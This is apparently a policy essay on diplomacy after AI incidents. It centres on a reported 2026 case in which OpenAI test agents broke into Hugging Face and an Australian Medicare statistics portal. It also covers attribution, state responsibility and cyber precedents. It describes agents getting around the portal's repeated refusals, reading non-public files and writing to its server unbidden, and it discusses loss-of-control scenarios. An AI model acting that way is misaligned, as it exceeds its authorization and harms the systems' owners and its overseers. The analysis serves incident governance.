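# What diplomacy can still contribute after a fast AI incident

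## What is over quickly in an AI incident and what is not

Diplomacy after an AI incident is contact between governments once an AI system has done damage across a border and the damage has stopped. Officials may use it to work out who was responsible, talk an injured state out of retaliating, pass on evidence, arrange repairs and compensation, or agree on rules to prevent a repeat. The subject became practical in 2026, when AI agents that the American company OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, and into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Both intrusions had ended before governments learned whose software was behind them.

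A chatbot returns text, while an AI agent runs code, opens web pages or logs in to services, looks at the result and picks its next step. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy states, has tried to standardize these terms. *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, a post on its AI policy site, defines agents as systems that perceive and act on their surroundings with some autonomy, using whatever tools the goal requires. It defines "agentic AI" as several agents that split up a task and pursue it together over longer periods with little supervision.

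The OECD defines an AI incident in *Name it to tame it* as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of legally protected rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. If harm was only possible, the OECD calls the event a hazard. The break-ins of 2026 do not fit neatly into either category. Fischer and Presta (2026) find in *AI Goes Off Script* that none of them clearly met the definition of a reportable incident in American state law, and that most exposed no personal data. A wider definition is more useful for relations between states, because a government that finds a foreign company's software inside its health service will want an explanation whether or not anybody was hurt. Unauthorised access therefore counts as an incident here, even where no statute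 covers it.

The acute phase of an incident is the period when it is still spreading or doing direct damage, and it ends at containment. The aftermath lasts from containment until the parties have settled responsibility, losses and new rules.

The acute phase of an AI incident moves at the speed of software. The programmer Willison writes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that the agents needed under 13 hours to gain administrator control of several server clusters at Hugging Face. Agents don't sleep or wait for colleagues to reply, and a developer can run hundreds of them at once. Governments are slower because they work through people. Before one foreign ministry can say anything of substance to another, somebody has to notice the event, convince a minister that the account is true, find out which agency has authority over it and clear a text with the others. Then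 the other side has to do the same. A binding agreement also requires negotiation and often a vote in a legislature. Some of this slowness is deliberate, because a wrong accusation against another state is hard to take back.

### Seven steps, and how long each takes

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) divides incident handling into detection, verification, containment, removal of the threat and recovery, which is close to the cycle that the US standards agency NIST recommends for computer security. These steps suit technical responders, but an incident that crosses a border also has political steps, and the table combines both. In the table, "response" means what the injured side does about the party it blames, whereas Gruetzemacher uses the word for containment and removal of the threat.

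| Step | What happens | Who mainly acts |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Someone notices the activity and confirms that it is real | Developer or victim; sometimes outside researchers |
| Containment | The activity stops and can no longer spread | Developer and victim; a national agency if it has emergency powers |
| Notification | The affected state learns of the incident, before anyone fully knows its cause or extent | Developer or victim, then national agencies |
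| Attribution | Investigators establish who caused it and for whom; governments decide whether to say so publicly | Developer, forensic firms, intelligence agencies, ministers |
| Response | The injured side acts against the party it holds responsible | Regulators, courts, foreign ministry; at worst, armed forces |
| Recovery | Victims restore their systems and seek their losses | Victim, developer, insurers, courts |
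| Rule-making | Governments change the law or make agreements to prevent a repeat | Legislatures, regulators, foreign ministries |

There have been too few AI incidents of this kind to calculate averages, but the cases of 2026 and the legal deadlines give a rough idea of the timing.

The time to detection varies most. Hugging Face disclosed the incident on 16 July, four days after the agents had spread across its server clusters, and OpenAI's own alarm followed on 19 July (OpenAI, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026). The Medicare breach happened in June, but OpenAI learned of it only in mid-August (Smalley and Greig, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*, 2026). A short acute phase can therefore end long before anybody knows about it. By then the agent may have finished what it was doing, leaving nothing to contain.

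Containment takes hours to days if the developer controls the machines the agents run on. OpenAI began stopping the relevant runs on the day of its alert. Containment could take far longer if the system works against its operators. Gruetzemacher thinks such a system might leave dormant copies of itself on other people's devices.

Legal deadlines for reporting an AI incident vary by jurisdiction. California gives developers 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to the statute's text as reproduced by Counsel Stack. From the start of 2027, New York and Illinois will allow 72 hours. New York applies a "reasonable belief" standard, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), so a developer there may have to report while it is still unsure. In the European Union,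 signatories of the code of practice for general-purpose models have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five to report a serious cybersecurity breach, according to the law firm BCLP's summary, *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The United States has no clear federal duty. A White House task force said in October 2026 that developers must disclose incidents immediately, but Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes the reporting process as still under design.

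Reporting deadlines don't help if an incident falls below the threshold for reporting. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* reports that Californian officials said this was true of the Hugging Face breach. These duties also only require companies to report to an authority, and none requires one government to tell another. In practice, OpenAI itself reported the Medicare breach to Australia on 10 September, through a generic inbox, and has sent warnings to dozens of institutions around the world, according to Ekonomist's *OpenAI kabul etti*, a Turkish report that relays the BBC.

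Attribution can be quick when the culprit is a developer that keeps records and owns up. OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face breach one day after its own alert. According to Willison's timeline, this happened almost by chance, when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that it had already done so. Ordinary cyberattacks are harder to attribute because the attacker hides and may plant evidence that points to someone else, and governments have often taken months to publicly name a state. A developer's logs can show which model acted, but a suspicious government will still want to know whether anyone in the developer's home state wanted it to.

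So far, the response has been only as fast as regulators and courts. Fischer and Presta report that the EU's AI Office judged OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face breach insufficient and opened an investigation. California sued the company in November, four months after the attack, according to YAC News' *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents* (2026). A government intent on retaliating could act much sooner, possibly before attribution is complete.

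After an incident, cancelling credentials and rebuilding servers takes days or weeks. Finding out what else the agents touched takes longer, and OpenAI has said that its review of past agent activity may last months. Claims for losses can continue for years after that.

Rule-making is slowest, though national governments can start early. UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents* reports that Australia accepted all 18 recommendations of an urgent review within months of learning about the Medicare breach. One of them is to consider mandatory reporting, which is still some way from a law. Rule-making between states takes longer. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* reports that the UN General Assembly scheduled an informal plenary for 15 December 2026 to build support for a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in May 2027.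 States would therefore still be at the stage of dialogue ten months after the July breach.

The steps also overlap. Between 13 and 19 July, Hugging Face had already begun its recovery while the same agents were still active inside OpenAI's network without OpenAI knowing it.

### How governments reach each other

An interstate channel is any standing means of contact between governments. The best known is the leaders' hotline. Washington and Moscow set theirs up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis showed how slow normal diplomatic traffic was. Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, quotes the Soviet ambassador recalling how he handed urgent messages to a telegraph runner and prayed that the runner would not stop to chat with a girl on the way. A 1971 agreement specified what the line was for, including reporting nuclear accidents and giving notice of planned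 missile launches. Beijing and Washington have had a hotline since 1998 and a separate military telephone link since 2008.

Embassies and foreign ministries, the level below leaders, handle most protests, explanations and requests. Technical channels connect specialists, such as national cyber response teams or AI safety institutes, who can swap malware samples or logs without negotiating. In a legal assistance request, one state's justice authorities formally ask another's to obtain evidence under the second state's law. These requests often take months, but they can lead to an order that a company has to obey, which informal contact between engineers cannot do.

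Newer arrangements specifically cover AI. The United States and China agreed on an AI incident channel in September 2026, but no American federal law requires companies to supply the information it would carry, as Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco* points out. A French-led declaration that November promised "early warning systems" for serious cyber and AI control incidents. Because it is voluntary, experts quoted in Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* doubt that it will work.

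A channel is also of little use if nobody answers. Ruhl, who favours an AI hotline, concedes that China has ignored such lines in a crisis, most recently over the spy balloon of 2023. He argues for a hotline mainly for the acute phase, when two governments might have only minutes to avert a catastrophe. The claim at issue here is that contact still matters after those minutes have passed.

### The claim and its rival

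Diplomacy does not need to be fast to help after an AI incident, because disputes could still arise months after the last agent has stopped. Containment does not settle what the other side believes about the agents, and it leaves several problems that no country can solve alone. The logs may be held under another state's law, where the victim's engineers cannot inspect them and its courts cannot compel their release. An injured government may suspect that a supposed accident was a deliberate operation, and a rival of the company's home state will give little weight to the company's word. The home government can at least open records or stake its own credibility on the company's account. Compensation across a border needs someone on the other side to enforce it, and a safety rule that binds developers in only one country leaves everyone exposed to developers elsewhere.

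Diplomacy may also have the most room in the aftermath of an incident. Analysts at Chatham House, the London policy institute, expect binding cooperation on AI to remain nearly impossible until a crisis weakens the vetoes against it. They cite as precedents the Chernobyl disaster, which led to international nuclear safety norms, and the 2008 financial crisis, which led to stronger capital requirements for banks. They add that crises produce some kind of governance, but not reliably good governance.

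The rival view is that engineers and emergency powers settle the outcome and diplomats only record it. Gruetzemacher's proposals show how this would work in the acute phase. For accidental losses of control, he wants circuit-breakers, which are automatic cut-offs installed beforehand, like a stock exchange's trading halts or a reactor's emergency shutdown. Emergency powers over data centres and national networks would back them up. He thinks some incidents may move too fast for people to make any decisions. If so, how bad things get depends on the equipment and legal powers already in place.

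Much of the aftermath also supports the rival view that diplomacy contributes little. GovAI lists researchers, developers, breached companies and government evaluators as the sources from which the public learned of the recent incidents, and does not list diplomats. In the European investigation, the Californian lawsuit and the Australian review, authorities are using their own powers. A government that can fine a foreign company or shut it out of a market may not need to ask the company's home state for anything. States may sign agreements once their interests already align, and Chatham House's own analysts worry that recent governance efforts "risk documenting this reality, instead of shaping it".

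This evidence does not fully support either side. Gruetzemacher leaves geopolitics out of his framework, but he still calls international coordination essential when a system is spread across borders, because the alternative may be to violate another country's sovereignty. The Australian case involved an ally of the United States and a company that eventually confessed, so it is a weak guide to what would happen between rivals if nobody confessed.

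The disagreement is about causes, so it has to be argued case by case, with the same four questions each time:

1. What was already fixed at containment?
2. What changed later?
3. Did contact between states cause the change?
4. What else could explain it?

The first question excludes anything that later talks could not change, such as data already copied or money already gone. The second is whether people acted differently, for example by handing over a log, making a payment or calling off a reprisal. A signed declaration counts only once it changes somebody's behaviour, and changes for the worse count as much as improvements. The third requires a mechanism, meaning something that passed between governments and led one of them to act differently than it otherwise would have. The fourth is whether a rival explanation accounts for the change, such as a technical fix, a domestic law, commercial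 pressure, or a state that never intended to retaliate.

Negotiators could do nothing about the explosion at Chernobyl or its fallout, but states later agreed to new international obligations. They could not have made those treaties without contact with each other. Reactors might have become safer even without the treaties, though, because the accident had frightened the people who ran them. We can't work out from a treaty's text how much of the improvement came from the treaty and how much from that fear.

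It is even harder to show that diplomacy prevented retaliation. Ruhl admits that most crisis communications are classified and that nobody can rerun history without the hotline. One of his better examples is from 2020, when American officials learned that the Chinese military feared a surprise US attack. General Mark Milley, the top US officer, reportedly assured his Chinese counterpart that none was coming. No war followed, but nobody outside the Chinese command can say whether one would have without the call.

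## The OpenAI agent in Australian government systems, 2026

Much of the Australian government's correspondence about the Medicare breach is public, whereas crisis calls between generals mostly stay classified. On 23 November 2026 Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament at Senator Fatima Payman's request. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) arranges them into a timeline, so readers can look for points where another government could have made a difference.

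### From the break-in to the prime minister

The agent broke in between about four and five in the morning on 19 June in Canberra, which was still 18 June in the United States. OpenAI's researchers had asked an internal model, which lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models, to research public spending on medicines. According to Information Age, it first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a national statistics agency. It then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public website where researchers look up aggregate figures. Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, runs the website.

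The portal repeatedly refused the agent's requests. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese later explained that the agent got around the refusals, read public and non-public files, and wrote to the internal server (Prime Minister of Australia, *Press conference*, 2026). Nobody had told the agent to break in, and neither OpenAI nor Services Australia noticed the intrusion.

OpenAI discovered the incident in August while reviewing billions of past agent runs for misbehaviour after the Hugging Face breach. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* dates the discovery to 11 August, and the tabled documents show that OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, Australian time. The company took another month to tell anyone in Australia. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed the delay to "validating and investigating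 the facts".

That month the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in California. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* reports that Marles had come to discuss Australian collaboration on the most advanced models. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a digest of other outlets' reporting, puts the meeting a week before OpenAI formally told the government about the breach. It is unclear whether Altman knew about the breach when they met.

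OpenAI emailed Services Australia at 2.42am on 10 September, using an address where the agency collects security tips from the public. The email described the weakness and what the model had read, and offered a briefing with supporting evidence. Staff found it at 2.12pm on Friday 11 September, during a daily check of the inbox, and began testing the claim after the weekend. On 15 September they confirmed that the weakness was real and reported it to the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence and cybersecurity agency.

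The news then reached Gallagher at the end of that week and Albanese at the weekend, nine days after the email. The national cybersecurity coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute, which would be natural contacts for a foreign counterpart, also had to wait nine days.

Officials had a technical briefing with OpenAI on 22 September. Gallagher said the government had not been confident until then that it knew what the agent had been doing (Fortune, *'Expressed my disappointment'*, 2026). Some staffers worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready. On 24 September, Australian time, Albanese phoned Altman and then told reporters about the breach in New York, where he was attending the UN General Assembly.

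### What the agent reached

OpenAI described the non-public material as aggregate health statistics and internal file names. The company said in its email that its review had found no evidence that the model had seen patient records, personal information or credentials, deleted anything, or kept a way to regain access. Albanese said there was no evidence of a wider compromise of Services Australia's network, though investigators were still examining what the agent had written to the server. Marles called the information "not particularly sensitive" and said it had since become public.

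It is less clear what the agent did at three other bodies. Albanese said on the day of disclosure that it might also have interacted with the websites of Victoria's health department, the crime statistics bureau of New South Wales and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Marles said that these contacts appeared "entirely normal" and involved only public information, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. That seems inconsistent with the later timeline, in which the agent tried to get non-public data from the institute, though Marles may have meant only that it did not succeed. The government had still not released its full review by mid-November, which Albanese attributed to national security, so outsiders have little beyond Marles's assurance.

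### Where the time went

Press reports usually give 84 days between the break-in and the notification, and 30 days between discovery and notification. Both figures use an American date for the start and an Australian date for the end. With every date in Australian time, the intervals are 83 and 29 days.

| Interval | Length | What could have shortened it |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in to discovery (19 June to 12 August) | 54 days | Better monitoring by OpenAI or Services Australia |
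| Discovery to notification (12 August to 10 September) | 29 days | A duty on OpenAI to report sooner; a channel between states only if Washington knew |
| Notification to the Signals Directorate (10 to 15 September) | 5 days | A contact point that somebody watches; perhaps a warning from an American agency |
| Signals Directorate to the prime minister's office (15 to 19 September) | 4 days | Clearer rules inside the Australian government |

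No foreign government could have shortened the first 54 days, because none had any information to pass on yet. OpenAI had the evidence in its records but had not looked at it.

Diplomacy had its best chance to help in the next 29 days. If OpenAI had told an American agency in August, and that agency had called the Signals Directorate the same day, the Australian government would have known about four weeks earlier. But OpenAI had no clear federal duty to tell the American government, and there is no sign that American officials knew about the Medicare breach in August. A legislature that imposed such a duty could just as well require the company to warn the victim directly, which would be quicker than going through two governments. Marles's trip shows that good contacts help little without the information. His government could get a meeting with the head of OpenAI, but it still learned of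 the breach from an email to a tip-off address.

An American warning might have saved the Australian government a few of the five days. The Signals Directorate would probably have treated a call from an allied agency as urgent. But Services Australia would still have had to check its own server. A staffed address for AI companies would have had much the same effect as the warning, without American help.

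The delay mattered even though the agent was long gone. Services Australia confirmed on 15 September that the weakness still existed, so anyone else who had found it over the summer could have used it. Early notification is therefore useful even after containment, whoever delivers it.

### What passed between Canberra and Washington

No public record has emerged of a formal exchange between the two governments about the breach. Albanese spoke briefly with President Donald Trump at a gala dinner in New York on 22 September, local time, the evening before he disclosed the breach. The New Daily's *Albanese meets Trump after President rejects AI call* (2026) describes a warm conversation and a selfie. Albanese had known about the breach since the weekend, but he declined to say whether he had raised it with Trump, according to a BBC report carried by MyJoyOnline, *OpenAI agent 'infiltrated' Australian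 government website, PM says*.

Conversations may have taken place without appearing on the public record. Intelligence agencies don't usually announce theirs, and Albanese told reporters that anything involving national security would stay confidential.

Albanese also had reasons to deal with the company without involving the White House. Trump had just used his UN speech to reject calls for more controls on AI. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) notes that Washington was already critical of Australia's social media ban for under-16s and its other rules for technology firms. A complaint to Trump could have turned a dispute with a cooperative company into another quarrel about regulating American business. This motive is a guess, but it would explain why two close allies might have said little to each other about the incident.

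Allied contact also left a gap that may have mattered more. After Albanese flew home, news broke that OpenAI's agents had also got into American government websites, including those of the Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission. He had not known this when he made the Medicare breach public, according to FBC News' *Government’s AI hack reveal all in the timing*. Either American officials knew by then and had not told him, or they did not know and a channel between the two governments could not have helped, because only OpenAI could have compiled the list of breached sites. Such a list would help an injured government judge whether it had been targeted, since an operation aimed at Australia would probably not have broken into the Securities and Exchange Commission as well.

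Albanese used the breach to argue for diplomacy on AI, but these efforts were not an attempt to settle the breach itself. On 21 September, Australia joined more than 20 other countries in backing a call, begun by the leaders of Finland and Norway, for control over the most advanced AI models. The Straits Times reports that the government seized on the breach to strengthen its case for joining, and Albanese cited it at the UN.

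### What came of it

On the day of disclosure, Albanese set up a taskforce under his department, with members from the Signals Directorate, the AI Safety Institute, Services Australia and two other offices. He referred the incident to a parliamentary committee on AI and said he would seek urgent advice on whether to involve the Australian Federal Police. He told reporters there would "obviously be legal consequences".

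OpenAI had faced no penalty for the Medicare breach by December. Members of parliament questioned the company in October, and one of them, Kate Chaney, asked the police at a hearing why there had been no prosecution. The police replied in writing that they had received no formal report of a crime, had opened no investigation and saw no need for further action at that stage, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. HeadTopics says that the government does not expect OpenAI to face any consequences, and no payment to Australia has come to light.

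The reason seems to lie in Australian law. It prohibits computer intrusion, and several Australian AI experts wanted a prosecution. But within days of the disclosure, government sources thought it unlikely that OpenAI had broken the law, according to The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*, a Russian report relaying the Australian broadcaster ABC. Tony Burke, the minister for home affairs, hinted at why when he said that nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". An offence that requires somebody to have intended the intrusion is hard to apply to a company whose software broke in while answering a research question.

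The Albanese government responded in November by proposing new laws based on the 18 recommendations of its review. One recommendation is a "failure to prevent" offence, which would make a developer criminally liable if its model did harm and it had not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. Prosecutors would not need to prove that the developer intended the harm. The government also plans a regulator that could penalize companies for refusing independent checks of their models or failing to report cyber incidents "rapidly". Companies that report in time would get some protection from penalties, though ministers have not said how many days they would have. Other recommendations address the government's own failings, such as unclear rules for escalating incident reports and old systems that do not need to be online.

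None of this was law by the start of December. In September the assistant minister for technology, Andrew Charlton, had spoken of introducing a bill on AI standards before the end of the year. By November the government was promising only further details by year's end, with the bill to follow in 2027.

### What diplomacy changed

Governments had little left to settle once the agent had stopped. Nobody could undo its reading of the files, but they contained nothing that could hurt a patient. The only continuing danger was the weakness that was still open.

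After the incident, Services Australia confirmed the weakness and worked on repairs, and the government closed the portal and moved its data to a better-protected site. OpenAI explained what its agent had done, and Altman admitted to Albanese that the company had "issues with protocols". Ministers also settled on a set of planned laws.

There is no evidence that contact between states caused any of these changes. The repairs followed from OpenAI's email, and the explanation came from a briefing between the company and Australian officials. Nobody has said that an American official pressed OpenAI to cooperate.

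Other explanations are easy to find. OpenAI had started its review because of the Hugging Face breach, and it announced a new framework for investigating and disclosing such incidents the week before Albanese called Altman. It also had commercial reasons to stay on good terms with a government that was trying to attract AI companies. The proposed laws also have domestic origins. Albanese had announced in July that he would legislate national AI standards, after the Australian breach but before anyone knew about it. The breach probably led the government to add the criminal offence and made reporting more urgent.

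On this evidence the rival view wins the Australian case. Engineers and domestic authorities handled nearly all of the aftermath.

This result may not generalize, because the dispute was between a government and a company from an allied country, over files that turned out to be harmless. Albanese called the direct implications "minor". Nobody in Canberra was considering retaliation against the United States, so the case cannot show whether diplomacy would have prevented it.

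I think the objection is right about retaliation, but the case is still informative about notification because the failures happened under such good conditions. OpenAI wanted to confess, Australia was friendly and the evidence was intact, yet the news took 38 days to get from OpenAI's security team to the prime minister's office. Rivals would face the same two bottlenecks, inside the company and inside the victim's government, before a hotline between leaders could help.

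Accepting that the intrusion was unintended was Canberra's easiest step, but it would be the hardest one between rivals. At the New York press conference a journalist asked whether a state was behind the agent, but in Australia that suspicion went no further. The government largely took OpenAI's word, and Marles repeated the company's explanation in public. If the same agent had entered a Chinese ministry's server, Beijing would have had little reason to believe an email from an American company, however complete the attached evidence. The list of American agencies that the agents had also entered might have persuaded Beijing, but Washington could well have wanted to keep it secret.

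## Establishing who is responsible

OpenAI answered most of the questions about the Medicare breach in a single email, explaining that its own model had broken in and that nobody had told it to. Governments rarely learn this much from the party responsible. After an ordinary cyberattack, investigators must find out which machines it came from, who was operating them, whom that person worked for and what the attacker wanted. Ministers must then decide whether to accuse anybody in public. Each step needs different evidence, and investigators can get one right and the next one wrong.

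### From a machine to a government

Rid and Buchanan (2014), in *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, treat attribution as a way of reducing uncertainty, not as a problem that is either solved or unsolved. Technical analysts ask how the intruder got in, intelligence analysts ask what kind of operation it was, and senior officials ask who is responsible and why. Confidence usually falls from the first of these questions to the last, because log files can show how somebody entered a network but seldom show the motive.

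In most investigations, analysts start by collecting the network addresses, domain names and malicious code that the intruder left behind, which security specialists call indicators of compromise. These may lead to a server, but attackers can rent servers abroad or hijack them without the owners noticing. A server's location is therefore weak evidence of who is responsible.

Tracing an attack from a machine to its operator often depends on someone's mistake. In 2014 a researcher at the security firm CrowdStrike traced the online handle "cpyy", used in a series of intrusions, to a man called Chen Ping, and then found his photo album. Pictures in a folder named "office" showed military hats and a building that the researcher matched to the headquarters of a Chinese army unit in Shanghai. Working hours can also help. American prosecutors noted that the servers of five Chinese officers they charged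 that year went quiet at lunchtime, overnight and at weekends, Shanghai time. Rid and Buchanan warn that a false flag operation could easily fake both working hours and language clues.

An identified operator may be a freelancer rather than a government employee. *Publicly attributing cyber attacks* (Egloff and Smeets, 2021) uses a scale by the researcher Jason Healey with ten degrees of state responsibility. Each step down the scale makes it easier for a government to deny responsibility. At the top, a government's own forces carry out the operation. Further down, the state orders outsiders to do it, encourages them, or knows about them and does nothing. At the bottom, the state forbids the operation and helps to stop it.

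Intelligence agencies hold most of the evidence that separates these degrees, such as intercepted calls. When Americans investigated Moonlight Maze, a large set of intrusions into the Pentagon, NASA and other bodies that came to light in 1998, they even checked old overhead images of suspect buildings for newly installed communications equipment. Rid and Buchanan conclude that only states can attribute the most sophisticated operations with much certainty.

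The damage gives some indication of intent. Saboteurs usually try to cause direct harm, while spies avoid it so that they can keep collecting intelligence. But attackers also make mistakes. Egloff and Smeets recall the worm that Robert Morris released in 1988, which he said was only supposed to measure the size of the internet. A bug made it disable many computers.

A government that knows the culprit may still keep quiet. Naming another state might deter the next attack, clarify what behaviour the government considers unacceptable, warn other victims or force the attackers to rebuild their tools. But the government might also reveal its sources, lose sight of hackers it was watching, spoil a negotiation or prejudice a trial. Egloff and Smeets add that a government can complain in private first and go public if that fails. The time between an attack and an accusation is therefore not all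 spent identifying the attacker.

### What AI changes

In an AI incident, one company may have trained the model, another may have built a product on it, and a customer may have given the product its task. A government may back any of them, or none. The Medicare case was unusually simple because OpenAI was both developer and user.

When a model acts outside its instructions, its actions may not show what its operator intended. Ordinary malware does what its author wrote, even if the author misjudged the effects. An agent chooses its own steps, so an honest transcript could show a harmless request followed by a break-in, but a good cover story would look the same. To tell them apart, investigators would want the model version, its settings, the tools it could use and the full transcript. They could then give the same model the same task and see whether it breaks in again. If it did, an accident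 would be more plausible. They would learn less from a run without a break-in, because a model can behave differently each time.

All this assumes that some company has the records. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that training produces, so anyone can run the model on their own hardware. Investigators who recognized the model would know who made it but not who had used it, and the developer would have no logs to give them. If a government blamed the developer's home state on this basis, it would be making the same mistake as blaming the country where a hijacked server is located.

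### When a state answers for private conduct

The main legal text is the Articles on State Responsibility, which the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001. They are not a treaty, but international courts treat many of them as customary law. Under them, a state is responsible for its own organs, such as ministries and armed forces, even when they exceed their authority or disobey instructions. This rule was written with soldiers and officials in mind, but if a ministry's AI agent broke into a foreign server against orders, the ministry would have trouble arguing that the disobedience cleared it.

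Under Article 8, a private company's conduct counts as the state's if the company acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. The International Court of Justice interprets control strictly. In 1986 it held that the United States was not responsible for the abuses of the Nicaraguan contras, even though it had armed, trained and financed them, because it lacked "effective control" over them. A tribunal for the former Yugoslavia proposed a looser test in 1999, but the court declined to adopt it for state responsibility in 2007. Government contracts or subsidies for an AI company would fall far short of effective control, so the United States was almost certainly not responsible for the Medicare breach under Article 8.

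Article 11 matters more in the aftermath, because what officials say after containment can change who is legally responsible. Under this article, a state also answers for private conduct that it acknowledges and adopts as its own. After students seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, Iran's leaders endorsed the occupation, and the court held that it had become an act of the Iranian state. A government that defended its company's break-in, or kept and used the stolen files, would come closer to adopting the break-in as its own.

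An injured state could also argue that the home state failed to take reasonable care. This duty of due diligence goes back to the Corfu Channel case of 1949, in which the International Court of Justice held that states must not knowingly let others use their territory to violate another state's rights. France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan accept that the duty binds them in cyberspace, while the United Kingdom, Israel and New Zealand have said they are not convinced that it does. In 2015, UN experts agreed only on a voluntary norm that states "should not" knowingly allow such use of their territory.

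The word "knowingly" matters because there is no sign that the American government knew about the Medicare breach in August, and it can hardly be held responsible for failing to stop something it had not heard of. Once an injured state sends notice, the home state can no longer claim it did not know if the same company's agents break in again. The injured state therefore has a legal reason to notify the home state even when it can get all the technical help it needs from the company.

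Governments already treat knowledge as a basis for blame. In September 2026, three American agencies accused Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of extracting capabilities from American models "likely with Chinese government awareness". China's commerce ministry called the claims groundless, according to AP's *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation*. Awareness is near the bottom of Healey's scale and would not make the conduct attributable to China under Article 8, but alleging it publicly still implicates Beijing in what the companies did.

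### How long governments take to name someone

The table shows how long the United States and its allies took to formally blame a state, or hackers working for it, after each of five large cyber incidents became public. In the SolarWinds case, spies hid malicious code in updates from an American software firm. In the Exchange case, hackers broke into Microsoft email servers around the world. The Viasat attack disabled satellite modems across Europe as Russia invaded Ukraine.

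| Incident | Became public | Formal attribution | Days | Blamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WannaCry | 12 May 2017 | 19 December 2017 | 221 | North Korea |
| NotPetya | 27 June 2017 | 15 February 2018 | 233 | Russia's military |
| SolarWinds | 13 December 2020 | 15 April 2021 | 123 | Russia's foreign intelligence service |
| Microsoft Exchange | 2 March 2021 | 19 July 2021 | 139 | Hackers affiliated with China's Ministry of State Security |
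| Viasat | 24 February 2022 | 10 May 2022 | 75 | Russia |

A company or government agency usually had a good idea of the culprit much earlier. Microsoft blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group on the day it disclosed the Exchange attacks. American agencies called SolarWinds "likely Russian in origin" after 23 days, and Ukraine's security service accused Russia of NotPetya after four days. The Viasat attribution may have been the quickest because the war had left governments few reasons to be tactful, though five cases are too few to be sure.

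### WannaCry

WannaCry was a worm that encrypted files and demanded a ransom in bitcoin. It infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and disrupted about a third of the trusts in England's National Health Service. Chatham House puts the cost at £92 million for the health service and around $8 billion worldwide. The worm spread using EternalBlue, a method of breaking into Windows that the US National Security Agency had developed and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers had leaked in April. Microsoft had released a fix in March, but many organizations had not installed it.

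Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, largely stopped the worm that day without any government's involvement. He saw that it tried to contact a web address nobody owned, and he registered the address for about ten dollars. The worm then shut itself down on any machine that could reach the address.

Three days later a Google researcher, Neel Mehta, pointed out that WannaCry shared code with earlier tools used by Lazarus, a hacking group that security firms associated with North Korea. A British minister said in October that his government believed North Korea was behind the attack. The White House formally blamed North Korea in December, with support from Britain, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Japan.

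In September 2018 the US Justice Department unsealed charges against Park Jin Hyok, a North Korean programmer, over WannaCry, the Sony Pictures hack and the theft of $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank. The US Treasury sanctioned him and his employer the same day, and the European Union sanctioned the employer in 2020. North Korea denied the allegations and claimed Park did not exist. American prosecutors charged two more North Koreans in 2021, but none of the three has stood trial.

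Publicly blaming North Korea for WannaCry did not noticeably restrain it. The FBI blamed North Korean hackers for stealing about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025. Chatham House finds that WannaCry led to reforms in British crisis management but to little international governance, because no institution had jurisdiction or a procedure ready.

Nobody treated the United States as responsible for WannaCry, although its National Security Agency had built the exploit used in the attack. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, criticized governments for stockpiling exploits, but the response went little further. This is an encouraging precedent for countries whose companies publish model weights, though the agency lost its tool to a leak, while these companies publish weights deliberately.

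### NotPetya

NotPetya began six weeks later, when attackers slipped malicious code into an update of M.E.Doc, a program that many companies in Ukraine used to file taxes. Once inside a company, the code stole passwords and used EternalBlue to spread from computer to computer. It displayed a ransom demand, but victims could not recover their files by paying. Investigators concluded that the attackers wanted to cause destruction and had disguised the attack as crime.

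This time, nobody could stop the attack by registering a web address. Within hours, a researcher, Amit Serper, found that a file with a certain name would protect an individual computer, but by then many firms had lost most of theirs. Firms contained the damage largely by unplugging the machines that still worked. Ukrainian police seized M.E.Doc's servers a week later. The shipping company Maersk reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers in ten days, and the White House later estimated the total damage at around $10 billion.

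Russia denied responsibility for NotPetya and pointed out that the attack had also hit Russian companies, including the state oil company Rosneft. This makes it harder to reassure a suspicious government by listing the American agencies that OpenAI's agents had also entered. A sceptic in Beijing could reply that NotPetya was deliberate even though it damaged its sponsor's own economy.

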